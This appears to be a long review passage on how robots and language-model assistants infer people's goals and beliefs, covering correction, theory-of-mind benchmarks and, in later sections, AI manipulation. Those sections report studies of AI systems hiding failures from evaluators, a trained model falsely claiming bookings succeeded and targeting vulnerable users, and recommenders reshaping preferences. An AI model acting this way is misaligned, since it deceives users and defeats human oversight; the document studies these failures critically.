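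Learning the biases did better on average than assuming either standard model. It failed almost completely with neither the optimal starting point nor any known rewards, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

Shah and colleagues were fairly pessimistic about learned planners, because a network only approximates planning. With an optimal person, the exact planner earned 98.1% and the learned ones around 87%, so the loss from approximation outweighed the benefit of flexibility. Their pessimism fits the results for the simulated people without noise. With most of the noisy ones, the exact planner did much worse because it wasn't designed for noise, and its average over all 12 simulated people was well below that of either successful learner. The study included no real people, who may well err differently in different tasks.

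### Mistakes about options and intentions

A robot can also be wrong about what else the person could have done. Suppose a robot thinks someone can reach both the mugs and the glasses, but the glasses are actually on a shelf too high for them. They take a mug on five mornings. If the robot assumes $\beta = 1$ and a difference in value of 2, the odds that they prefer mugs rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, to about 22,000 to one. The odds should not have changed, because the person could only reach the mugs.

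Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). Skalse and Abate report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the earlier paper showed the error can be catastrophic. It is also easy to make, because a robot may not know how high somebody can reach or that they have promised to leave the good glasses for guests.

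A robot can also misjudge whether the person is trying to teach it, which a pragmatic robot assumes and a literal one doesn't. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan asked what happens when a robot is wrong about this. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-stacking example shows how the literal reading can be safer.

In that example, a person who wants the wide shape puts their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape puts it there half the time, or never if they are signalling. The table shows how often the pair finishes the shape the person wants, assuming that 10% of people want the wide one.

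| | Person isn't signalling | Person is signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 90% | 90% |
| Pragmatic robot | 55% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it fails everyone who wants the wide one, but its success rate doesn't depend on whether people are signalling. Compared with the literal robot, the pragmatic robot gains 10 points when it is right about the person and loses 35 when it is wrong, so it does better overall only if at least 78% of people are signalling. If 20% of people wanted the wide shape, only half would need to be signalling. The case for the literal reading is therefore strongest when the robot already has good reason to expect one goal.

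The pragmatic robot is also more confident when it is wrong. When it sees a block at the side, it is almost certain that the person wants the wide shape, but if people aren't signalling, the true probability is 18%.

A literal robot can still benefit from a person who teaches, as it did in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation task. A designer who is unsure how people will behave can therefore get some of the advantage without choosing the pragmatic reading.

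### When a correction is not enough

Overconfidence is most dangerous when the person tries to correct the robot. Suppose someone has taken four steps to the left and the robot, assuming $\beta = 1$, is 99.97% sure that they want a mug. The robot reaches for a mug, and the person waves it away. The robot assumes that people do this 95% of the time when it is making a mistake and 5% of the time when it isn't, so the wave divides the odds that they want a mug by 19. The robot is still 99.4% sure and carries on. Only a third wave would bring the probability below one half.

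If the person's $\beta$ is really 0.25, the robot should have assigned a probability of only 88% after the four steps, and one wave would then have lowered it to 28%. The robot interpreted the wave correctly but had given the walking far too much weight.

A robot that models people as irrational can even treat the wave itself as a mistake. Milli and colleagues argue that a robot serving people's real preferences shouldn't blindly obey someone who is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite this argument and warn that the same reasoning would lead the robot to take control away from that person.

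More data won't necessarily correct a robot's overconfidence about what a person wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own. As recordings accumulate, the estimate stabilises and looks more precise, but it may be converging on the wrong reward.

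Some errors fade as the observer sees more choices. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still learning which of several options gives the most reward. When the observer misjudged how uncertain the learner was at the start, its errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 choices. Assuming the wrong kind of randomness in the learner's choices also produced errors. These came from the form of the model, not from a starting guess that later data could outweigh.

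One remedy is to consider more hypotheses, for example by having a language model suggest goals, as BALI does. Adding goals is safer than adding ways people might be irrational. Shah and colleagues' unconstrained planner earned 2.6%, and Skalse and Abate's worst cases arise from allowing every possible reward function. The evidence so far favours a long list of fairly simple goals and a planner that stays close to sensible behaviour.

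A robot can also limit its confidence by keeping a minimum weight on every possibility, which helped TALENTS adjust when its partner changed. With the same rule and $\alpha = 0.05$, the kitchen robot would be 97% sure of "mug" after four steps, and one wave would lower that to 63%. By the earlier figures, fetching the mug would then save an expected 0.3 seconds, while bringing a spoon would save one second. The robot should therefore switch to bringing a spoon, even though its $\beta$ is still wrong. But it will also hesitate more with people it has understood correctly.

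Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned rewards carefully, combining them with other kinds of data, and using planners that allow for errors in the reward. These are sensible precautions, but Skalse and Abate don't test in their paper how much any of them helps.

The robot might also notice that none of its explanations fits the person's behaviour. Suppose $\beta$ can be 1, for a person who is after a mug or a bowl, or 0, for a person whose movements have nothing to do with either, and the robot starts by treating the two values as equally likely. The person steps left, right, left and right again. This sequence has a probability of 0.011 at $\beta = 1$, whichever the goal, and 0.0625 at $\beta = 0$. The robot therefore gives $\beta = 0$ a probability of 85%, so it should ask the person instead of guessing between mugs and bowls.

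Checks like this improved the predictions of Pöppel and Kopp's switching method and of ROTE, but a model can predict well for the wrong reason. Someone who has come to fix the hinge on the left cupboard will walk straight to it, just as they would to get a mug. A robot that assumes they want a mug would predict those steps correctly, and would probably offer them one before they took out a screwdriver.

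## Do language models help more when they model minds explicitly?

A designer can ask a language model what the person is thinking. Given a description of the kitchen, the model can infer whether the person knows that somebody swapped the mugs and bowls, predict which cupboard they will open, and suggest what the robot should fetch. These are three separate abilities, and many popular tests of theory of mind in language models measure only the first. Systems such as AutoToM use the language model to generate hypotheses and Bayes' rule to weigh them. Other designers leave more of the reasoning, often all of it, to the language model.

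### Mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 language models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it to the supermarket checkout. The models had to answer whether Mary knows about the mould and whether she will pay for the can or report the mould. The third question adds that she paid, and the models had to judge whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows how often five of the models were right.

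| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A score of 15.3% is much too low to come from guessing. GPT-4o answered the first question correctly almost every time, but it usually called actions like Mary's unreasonable, which would be correct only if she knew about the mould. The kitchen robot makes the same mistake when it assumes everyone knows about the swap.

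Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its score for predicting behaviour to only 62.8%. In one story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and the model must predict whether her neighbour will offer to help. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away, without considering that the neighbour couldn't see the snake. Reminding the model of its own answer about what the character knew raised GPT-4o's score to 82.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference to either model's score.

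Extra training helps less than a reminder, at least for small models. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) used the same stories to test Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model predicted behaviour correctly 28.9% of the time by default, 37.1% after brief training on a related question, 63.2% with a reminder and 69.7% with both. Showing the untrained model the related question and its answer raised its accuracy on behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its score on judging what was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

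An assistant in a real kitchen gets a reminder only if its designer builds one in, and the designer has to know which belief will matter. Models can also fail to apply what they can state when they play games. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 could describe the turn-taking solution to a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, but it did not take turns when it played.

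All the models in the table are now well behind the best available. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports the newest evidence, from September 2026 tests on 1,800 questions about higher-order theory of mind, such as beliefs about beliefs. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-6 Sol answered 59.4% correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 59.1%. With SimToM, a method that has the model pick out what a character knows and then answer from that viewpoint, the two scored 57.6% and 59.2%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 57.7% to 40.8%. Another method, HOPTRACE, raised all three to between 70% and 73%. Explicit reasoning about minds can therefore still improve the answers of strong models, but the effect depends heavily on the method. The main runs did not use extended thinking, so the models can probably do better. The test also covers only answering questions.

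### Talking to people

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that improve a model's answers about beliefs also make it more helpful in conversation. They prompted GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B either to anticipate the user's needs and next questions or to work out what the user knows and wants before answering. They also trained both models on belief stories paired with correct answers, and trained Llama by reinforcement learning.

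None of the four methods significantly improved results in maths, coding or document editing. In simulated conversations about maths, physics and moral questions, the best method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 83.2% to 83.4%. Llama's accuracy started at 71.4%, and all four methods lowered it slightly. Training on stories cut Llama's physics score from 74.8% to 68.2%, a statistically significant loss, and made it worse at coding.

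The results for emotional support were better. The prompt about anticipating needs raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58 on one set of conversations and from 7.36 to 7.54 on another. The prompt about the user's viewpoint raised Llama's average by 0.12 and 0.08. All these gains were significant. But reinforcement learning lowered Llama's rating for ethical conduct by 0.35 on the first set and 0.40 on the second, and training on stories lowered it by 0.27 and 0.16.

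Even the gains may have little to do with theory of mind. The prompt that worked best for GPT-4o also includes instructions to add helpful information and keep a supportive tone, which could raise ratings for emotional support without the model understanding the user any better.

Gong and colleagues then recruited 100 people to discuss problems such as academic pressure with either the GPT-4o or the Llama versions. Over three rounds, each person ranked the anonymous replies. The GPT-4o version prompted to consider the user's viewpoint had an average rank of 2.43, where 1 is best, and the unmodified version had 2.53. The differences were not significant for either model ($p = 0.52$ for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). Participants barely agreed with each other's rankings, with agreement of 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They may have found the replies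 nearly equivalent or wanted different things from them.

Reinforcement learning raised Llama's score on one set of belief questions from 60.5% to 80.6%, yet people ranked that version first only 11.3% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified one. GPT-4o's score improved much less, from 49.0% to 52.0% on another set of belief questions with the best method. The study is therefore good evidence that these methods don't help much, but it doesn't show how useful a much better understanding of the user would be.

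People, on the other hand, seem to benefit from modelling the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Working with GPT-4o raised accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. People whose messages showed a better grasp of the AI's knowledge did better with its help, although they were no better at answering questions alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people adapt to the AI while current models do not adapt to people. Their evidence is correlational and does not show how much an adaptive model would help.

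### Watching a partner and predicting one

An assistant that shares a home with someone has to fit its actions to theirs. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two simulated agents, a "human" and a "robot", on 1,000 household tasks such as moving plates to the kitchen. Language models controlled both agents, which knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects and could not talk to each other.

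The researchers tested all eight combinations of three features. The first let agents in the same room see what their partner was doing, the second let agents in the same room pool what they knew about where objects were, and the third required agents to predict their partner's next action before choosing their own. The table shows the effects of seeing the partner and of adding prediction, without pooled knowledge. Wasted effort is the share of all actions spent on unnecessary rearranging.

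| Planner | Wasted effort, partner's actions hidden | Wasted effort, partner's actions visible | Success, partner's actions visible | Success with prediction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.3% | 58.5% | 58.8% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.4% | 36.5% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 28.1% | 83.6% | 78.4% |

Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort for every planner. Pooling knowledge about objects barely changed success for the three stronger planners, but it shortened tasks by 25% with Gemini and 23% with DeepSeek. Pooling harmed the weakest planner unless the agents could also see each other, perhaps because the planner couldn't identify why objects kept moving.

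With prediction, the agents mentioned their partners far more often in their reasoning, but their success rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of planner and shared information, by between 2.1 and 7.1 percentage points. In the remaining combination it rose by 1.9 points, which could easily be chance.

Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that agents left jobs undone because they expected their partner to do them. If doing a job twice wastes 10 seconds and leaving it undone wastes 30, an agent should skip the job only when it is more than 75% sure that its partner will do it. In these tests, even the best predictor correctly named the type of its partner's next action only about 35% of the time. More accurate predictions did less damage, at least for DeepSeek. When its agents shared no information, its robot identified the type of the human's current or next action 28% of the time, and having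 to predict lowered success by 7.1 points. When they shared both kinds of information, the robot was right 49% of the time, and having to predict lowered success by 2.4 points.

The models predicted their partner's next action, not its beliefs, and the "human" partner was another language model. The prompt that asked for a prediction was also longer and included a list of everything the partner could do. Each planning step was limited to 250 generated tokens (short pieces of text), so the prediction may have left less room for other reasoning. The experiment is better evidence against adding a prediction step to planners like these than against modelling partners in general.

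### Guesses that have to prove themselves

Other systems use predictions about a partner more cautiously. In *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), an agent built on GPT-4 writes guesses about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock". It uses each leading guess to predict the player's next choice, then updates that guess's score, $V$, by

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V),$$

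where $r$ is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent treats a guess as confirmed once $V$ reaches 0.7. A guess that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row, which bring it to 0.76, and a single mistake then drops it to 0.23. This lets the agent change its mind quickly when the other player changes strategy. Until a guess passes the threshold, the agent relies on its most recent one.

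Cross and colleagues compared this agent with one that shared its prompts and planning structure but did not form or test hypotheses about other players. They also tested other language-model agents and two reinforcement-learning methods. The hypothesis-testing agent scored highest in all nine versions of a two-player game based on rock-paper-scissors. It also scored highest in a cooking task, but its lead was significant only with partners who did their share. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it scored highest in half of the ten scenarios, but a reinforcement-learning method called OPRE scored highest overall, possibly because OPRE collected resources more efficiently.

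Testing hypotheses was an important part of the method. Both variants that did this while using the theory-of-mind prompts averaged more than 10 points in every version of the two-player game. GPT-4 found the right explanation only some of the time by reasoning alone. A variant that tested hypotheses without those prompts did very well against opponents who adapted but struggled against those with a fixed strategy. So some of the benefit comes from trial and error, which would help with any hidden pattern, and some seems to come from asking the model about the other player's strategy.

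All the other players were programs, and each result averages only five episodes. The method can need eight language model calls per update before it confirms a guess, but only two afterwards.

### Anticipating the user's reply

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to predict how a user would respond to its work. With their method, CToM, the assistant writes a draft, predicts the user's reply and revises the draft if the predicted reply is a complaint. The user sees only the final version. During training, a simulated user also replies to the discarded drafts, so the assistant can learn from every prediction.

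The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a larger Qwen model played the user. The table gives the average scores out of 100. The third version drafts and revises as CToM does and has the same reward, but is not trained to predict replies.

| Version | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained assistant | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
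| Drafting and revising, no prediction training | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| CToM | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

Both CToM and the third version have the drafting loop, so the loop can't explain CToM's advantage of 1.8 points in maths, 4.1 in coding and 1.1 in writing. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but training in prediction raised the score in all six comparisons that Zeng and colleagues made. Among conversations in which the user had to reply, it also reduced the number of replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

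The assistant may have learned only which mistakes to look for, which is narrower than theory of mind. The simulated user had reference information about the task, so its replies often pointed out real mistakes. Learning to predict those replies could improve the assistant's work even if it learned nothing about what users believe. CToM also used the same simulated user for training and testing. Real people are likely to be less predictable, and Zeng and colleagues name a study with human users as the most important next step.

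### Two views of one building

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which five people each built a small structure from coloured pieces with a real robot arm. The person and the robot each had a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither could see the other's. For each of four pictures the person might have, the robot asked the language model GPT-5.4 nano what the person would probably do, then compared the answers with what the person had done. This is inverse planning with a language model in place of the planner.

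The pairs needed an average of 5.2 steps with this robot and 6.4 with an otherwise identical version that didn't estimate the person's beliefs. Trust scores averaged 84.9 with the first and 81.1 with the second, up from 68.6 before the experiment. With a third robot, trained by reinforcement learning, only one person finished. The other four gave up in frustration, and trust fell to 57.1. In simulation, two agents trained by reinforcement learning had always completed the task together, but neither ever completed it with a language model.

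Among these studies, only Mangalindan and colleagues provide evidence that explicit goal inference by a language model helps a real person with a physical task. That evidence is thin because the saving of 1.2 steps across five people could be chance, the robot updated its estimate of the person's goal only twice in a typical session, and the true goal was always on its short list of possible goals.

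### Using a belief and working one out

Inferences about a person's goal are easier to check than inferences about their beliefs, because an experimenter can assign the goal. To make beliefs checkable too, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had language models play hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. In each round both players choose one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and otherwise the hider does. The researchers could therefore check separately whether a model played well, predicted its opponent's choices and correctly identified its opponent's beliefs.

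Qwen2.5-7B learned to play better without learning to report its opponents' beliefs accurately. Training on good moves raised its average result as the seeker from −13.5 to 2.3 points per 50-round match against an opponent that modelled how other players learn. A second training format, which also had the model describe its opponent's strategy, improved its play too, but the resulting model's reports of what its opponents believed were less accurate than always answering 50%.

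GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had trouble inferring an opponent's belief but could use it when told. When it was given the opponent's true belief, the share of its decisions that matched the best available action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%, though this result comes from only 54 decisions. When it had to report the belief itself before predicting the opponent's next move, its predictions did not reliably improve, and the beliefs it reported were less accurate than always answering 50%. The opponents' beliefs came from unfamiliar mathematical rules, however. A person's belief about where the bowls are should be easier to infer, because it depends mostly on what they have seen.

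Supplying a belief might help a model only by drawing its attention to the opponent. A designer can test this by comparing true beliefs with shuffled ones, which have the same form but the wrong content. The researchers ran this test on a different model, trained by reinforcement learning, and found no clear difference in its predictions, although some of its actions changed. A model can therefore react to information about beliefs without using it well.

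GPT-5.4 benefited more from correct information about a belief than from an instruction to infer one. Gu and colleagues' reminders and the household agents that could see each other fit the same pattern. The kitchen robot's designer could have it record who was present when the mugs and bowls changed places and add that record to the language model's prompt. The robot would need cameras and a memory good enough to detect that the person was out.

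## Using a partner model to steer the partner

A robot that records who saw the mugs and bowls change places can warn the people who missed it, but it can also work out what to withhold from them. Even a perfectly accurate model would not solve this problem, because a system that can predict how its actions will change a person can raise its own score by changing that person.

Suppose the kitchen robot scores a point whenever someone is satisfied with what it brings, and it can reach mugs more easily than bowls. It could influence the person's actions by standing in front of the bowls, their beliefs by letting them think the bowls are dirty, or their preferences by offering coffee every morning until they no longer want cereal.

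People influence each other in all these ways when they cooperate. A driver edging towards a gap affects what the next driver does, a colleague who mentions that the bowls have moved changes what others believe, and a good teacher changes what pupils want to read. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that public health campaigns, such as those against smoking, try to change what people want.

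*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. Under this definition, a car edging towards a gap is coordinating with the other driver as long as that driver can see what it is trying to do. Influencing a belief is help if it makes the belief more accurate, and manipulation if the robot hides the truth for a purpose it doesn't reveal. Influence on preferences is harder to judge. One could ask whether the person would accept the influence if they understood it, but the influence itself might change their answer.

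### Influence that nobody asked for

Using a compressed summary of the partner does not prevent steering. LILI, which summarises a partner in eight numbers, learned to steer its air-hockey opponent because future interactions counted towards its reward. Xie and colleagues write that influence arises "without any explicit reward or encouragement".

One example is a self-driving car that meets the same commuter every day and earns reward for slowing the commuter down near roadworks. If it brakes suddenly, the commuter slows down that day but avoids the car from then on. The car does better in the long run if it first gains the commuter's trust, then slows down gradually when it needs to. This could make the road safer, but the method would find the same strategy if the car's reward served only its owner.

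The eight numbers predict what happens to the car, so they need not encode what the commuter wants. A commuter who is happy to follow and one who is late for a hospital appointment would get the same numbers if they drove the same way. The reward that Wang and colleagues added for getting a partner to settle on one strategy also does not depend on whether the partner likes that strategy.

A robot that estimates its partner's reward could check whether its influence leaves the partner worse off, but it will do so only if a designer makes this part of its objective. In Swamy and colleagues' simulations, the robot car used its estimate only to predict the other driver while pursuing its own reward.

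### Hiding the broken bowl

When people's approval serves as the reward, a system can get more of it by influencing what they believe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to behave more like the examples they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when these evaluators see only part of what the system did.

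Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a course of events $s$. The evaluator sees only an observation $o$, such as a log file, and gives each possible course of events a probability $B(s \mid o)$. Their feedback then reflects

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

so RLHF trains the system to make events look good to the evaluator.

Suppose the robot tries to fetch a glass bowl from a high shelf while the person is out, and drops it half the time. If the bowl breaks, the robot can leave the pieces on the floor or hide them in a drawer. The person values a bowl on the table at 10, pieces on the floor at −5, and pieces in the drawer at −7 because someone may cut their hand. The attempt is worth 2.5 on average if the robot leaves any pieces on the floor, and 1.5 if it hides them.

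But if the person returns and finds no bowl and no pieces, they can't tell whether the robot hid an accident or never tried, which would be worth 0. If they think these equally likely, they value the scene at −3.5 on average, which is better than the −5 for visible pieces. The person's feedback then averages 3.25 for hiding the pieces and 2.5 for leaving them visible, so the robot learns to hide them. It would learn to leave them on the floor only if the person thought an empty floor was more than 71% likely to mean a hidden accident.

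Lang and colleagues use the example of an assistant that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. In their simulations, the assistant switched from hiding errors, a failure they call deceptive inflation, to installing openly at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

They also describe an opposite failure, overjustification, in which the system wastes effort showing that it did well. One of their examples is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They also prove that, if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, RLHF leads to at least one of these failures whenever no behaviour is both the best and the best-looking.

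### Working out what the evaluator thought they saw

A possible remedy is to treat feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early experiment in training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the system had an accurate model of their belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it could attribute their approval to grasping.

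In the kitchen, a robot that knows the person's beliefs would treat the −3.5 rating as the average of two values, one for hiding the pieces and one for not trying. If the person has also watched the robot do nothing and rated that 0, hiding the pieces must be worth −7, so the robot should leave them on the floor. Without the second rating, the robot can't work out either value. For example, hiding the pieces could be worth 3 and not trying −10, which also average −3.5, and a robot that settled on those values would still hide the pieces.

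Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and show that it can be large enough to permit very bad behaviour. They ran four simulated tests in which ordinary RLHF failed. Taking the evaluator's beliefs into account produced the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one success to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

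Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, with a number for how strongly the evaluator thinks each is present. They do this because real evaluators don't assign probabilities to whole sequences of events. The ambiguity disappears if these beliefs vary enough across observations to determine the value of every combination of features that can occur. Designers don't know which features an evaluator uses, so they propose a broader model that can represent any values and feedback the true model could produce. Lang and Forré suggest building it from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but they have not yet tested this.

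A model of the evaluator's beliefs could also make deception easier. A robot that can predict what people will conclude from an empty floor can use that prediction to interpret their feedback or to decide what to leave on the floor. So the correction helps only if the robot uses the model to find out what people value and is then trained to pursue that, with no extra reward for approval.

### Preferences that a system can change

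Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to people whose preferences change. Their model adds the person's current cognitive state, $\theta_t$, which the system's actions can alter. Each $\theta$ comes with its own reward function, so a designer has to decide which one should judge each action. An obvious choice is the one that the person has at the time:

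$$U = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to using this objective.

They give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 at first, while leaving him alone scores 10. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores 100. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

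Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement immediately but damages the user's trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead can take that damage into account.

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. Using initial preferences as the standard can also push people away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

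"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful. The strictest requires every possible version of the person to consider the system's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. In the paper's example of a person named Bob, this objective allows the system only to leave him alone.

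The same numbers can also describe influence that many people would welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has started exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants them in future, even when she is tired. This example is mathematically identical to Bob's, so a rule that uses only the rewards and transitions can't allow the trainer's influence while forbidding the recommender's. The designer also has to judge which changes are acceptable.

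Kanwal and Tran propose making that judgement central to AI alignment. In their view, a system should influence people's preferences only in ways that they endorse on reflection, that rest on accurate information and that leave them more capable. This gives a framework, but measuring whether someone truly endorses a change remains difficult because their standards may have changed too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that personalised assistants still target the user's currently inferred preferences.

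### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when it is rewarded for users' approval. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. It also learned to leave out the risks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, if users who went ahead tended to rate it more highly afterwards.

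In a later version of the simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and encouraged their harmful impulses, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This let it gain approval from the vulnerable users without losing any from the rest. It wasn't given a separate model of the user, and the effect persisted when the background information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

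Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to the subtler tactic of talking users out of booking. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users, often missed the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, training did not change the model's scores on these tests.

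The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results show that training can find such users but not how common they are among real users. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns, too short to show a lasting change in anyone's preferences. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites evidence that agents given hidden objectives can steer users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, and can measurably shift their beliefs during everyday advice conversations. Because those agents were given their hidden objectives, the evidence doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such objectives.

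### Do assistance games remove the incentive?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's success depends on the person's true reward rather than on human feedback. The robot that broke the glass bowl would leave the pieces on the floor, because the true reward for doing so is 2.5, compared with 1.5 for hiding them.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. An assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then do nothing, which is worth 0, or run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. With a log, they run it only when the software works,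 for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals when its installation has failed.

This argument assumes that the assistant can't change the reward. In Laidlaw and colleagues' building game, the blueprint stays the same. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) let preferences change between rounds, but they fix the sequence before play begins, so the assistant can't affect it. If an assistant could change what the person wants, the game would need a rule for choosing between the old and new preferences. Scoring each step by the person's current preferences would again reward the assistant for converting Bob.

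The assistant also needs a true reward to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues could supply one because their simulator contained the blueprint. For most of what people want at home, a designer would have to infer the reward from behaviour or feedback, and errors in the model of the person could make the assistant pursue the wrong goal.

An assistant may have reason to withhold information even with a fixed reward and a correct model of the person. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses between two settings for a computer command. One setting is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. The person follows the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$. With the summary, they compare an expected value of 4 with 0, choose correctly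 98% of the time and earn 3.93 on average. With the full page, they choose correctly only 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and their average falls to 3.86, so the assistant should show the summary.

The advantage of 0.07 depends entirely on how the person makes mistakes. Someone who always picked the better setting would earn 4 with either page, so the assistant would have no reason to withhold the details.

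Emmons and colleagues identify two other reasons to withhold or distort information. An assistant that knows which software versions are compatible but can't tell the person may remove the incompatible ones from the list the person sees. It may also misrepresent the available options to learn which kind the person prefers. If both sides can communicate freely and the person chooses as well as possible, there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant doesn't interfere with what the person sees. In practice, messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

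*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* uses the word "interference" rather than "deception" when an assistant hides information, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can allow for what it hides and still form accurate probabilities. Most users don't know their assistant's policy, so they could easily mistake a filtered list for a complete one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot gives people more control over the outcome when it interprets their actions as deliberate signals, even if its model of them is inaccurate. Being easy to correct protects people when the robot has misunderstood what they want. It is less useful once a system has changed what they want, because someone it has turned into a conspiracy theorist, for example, won't ask it to stop.
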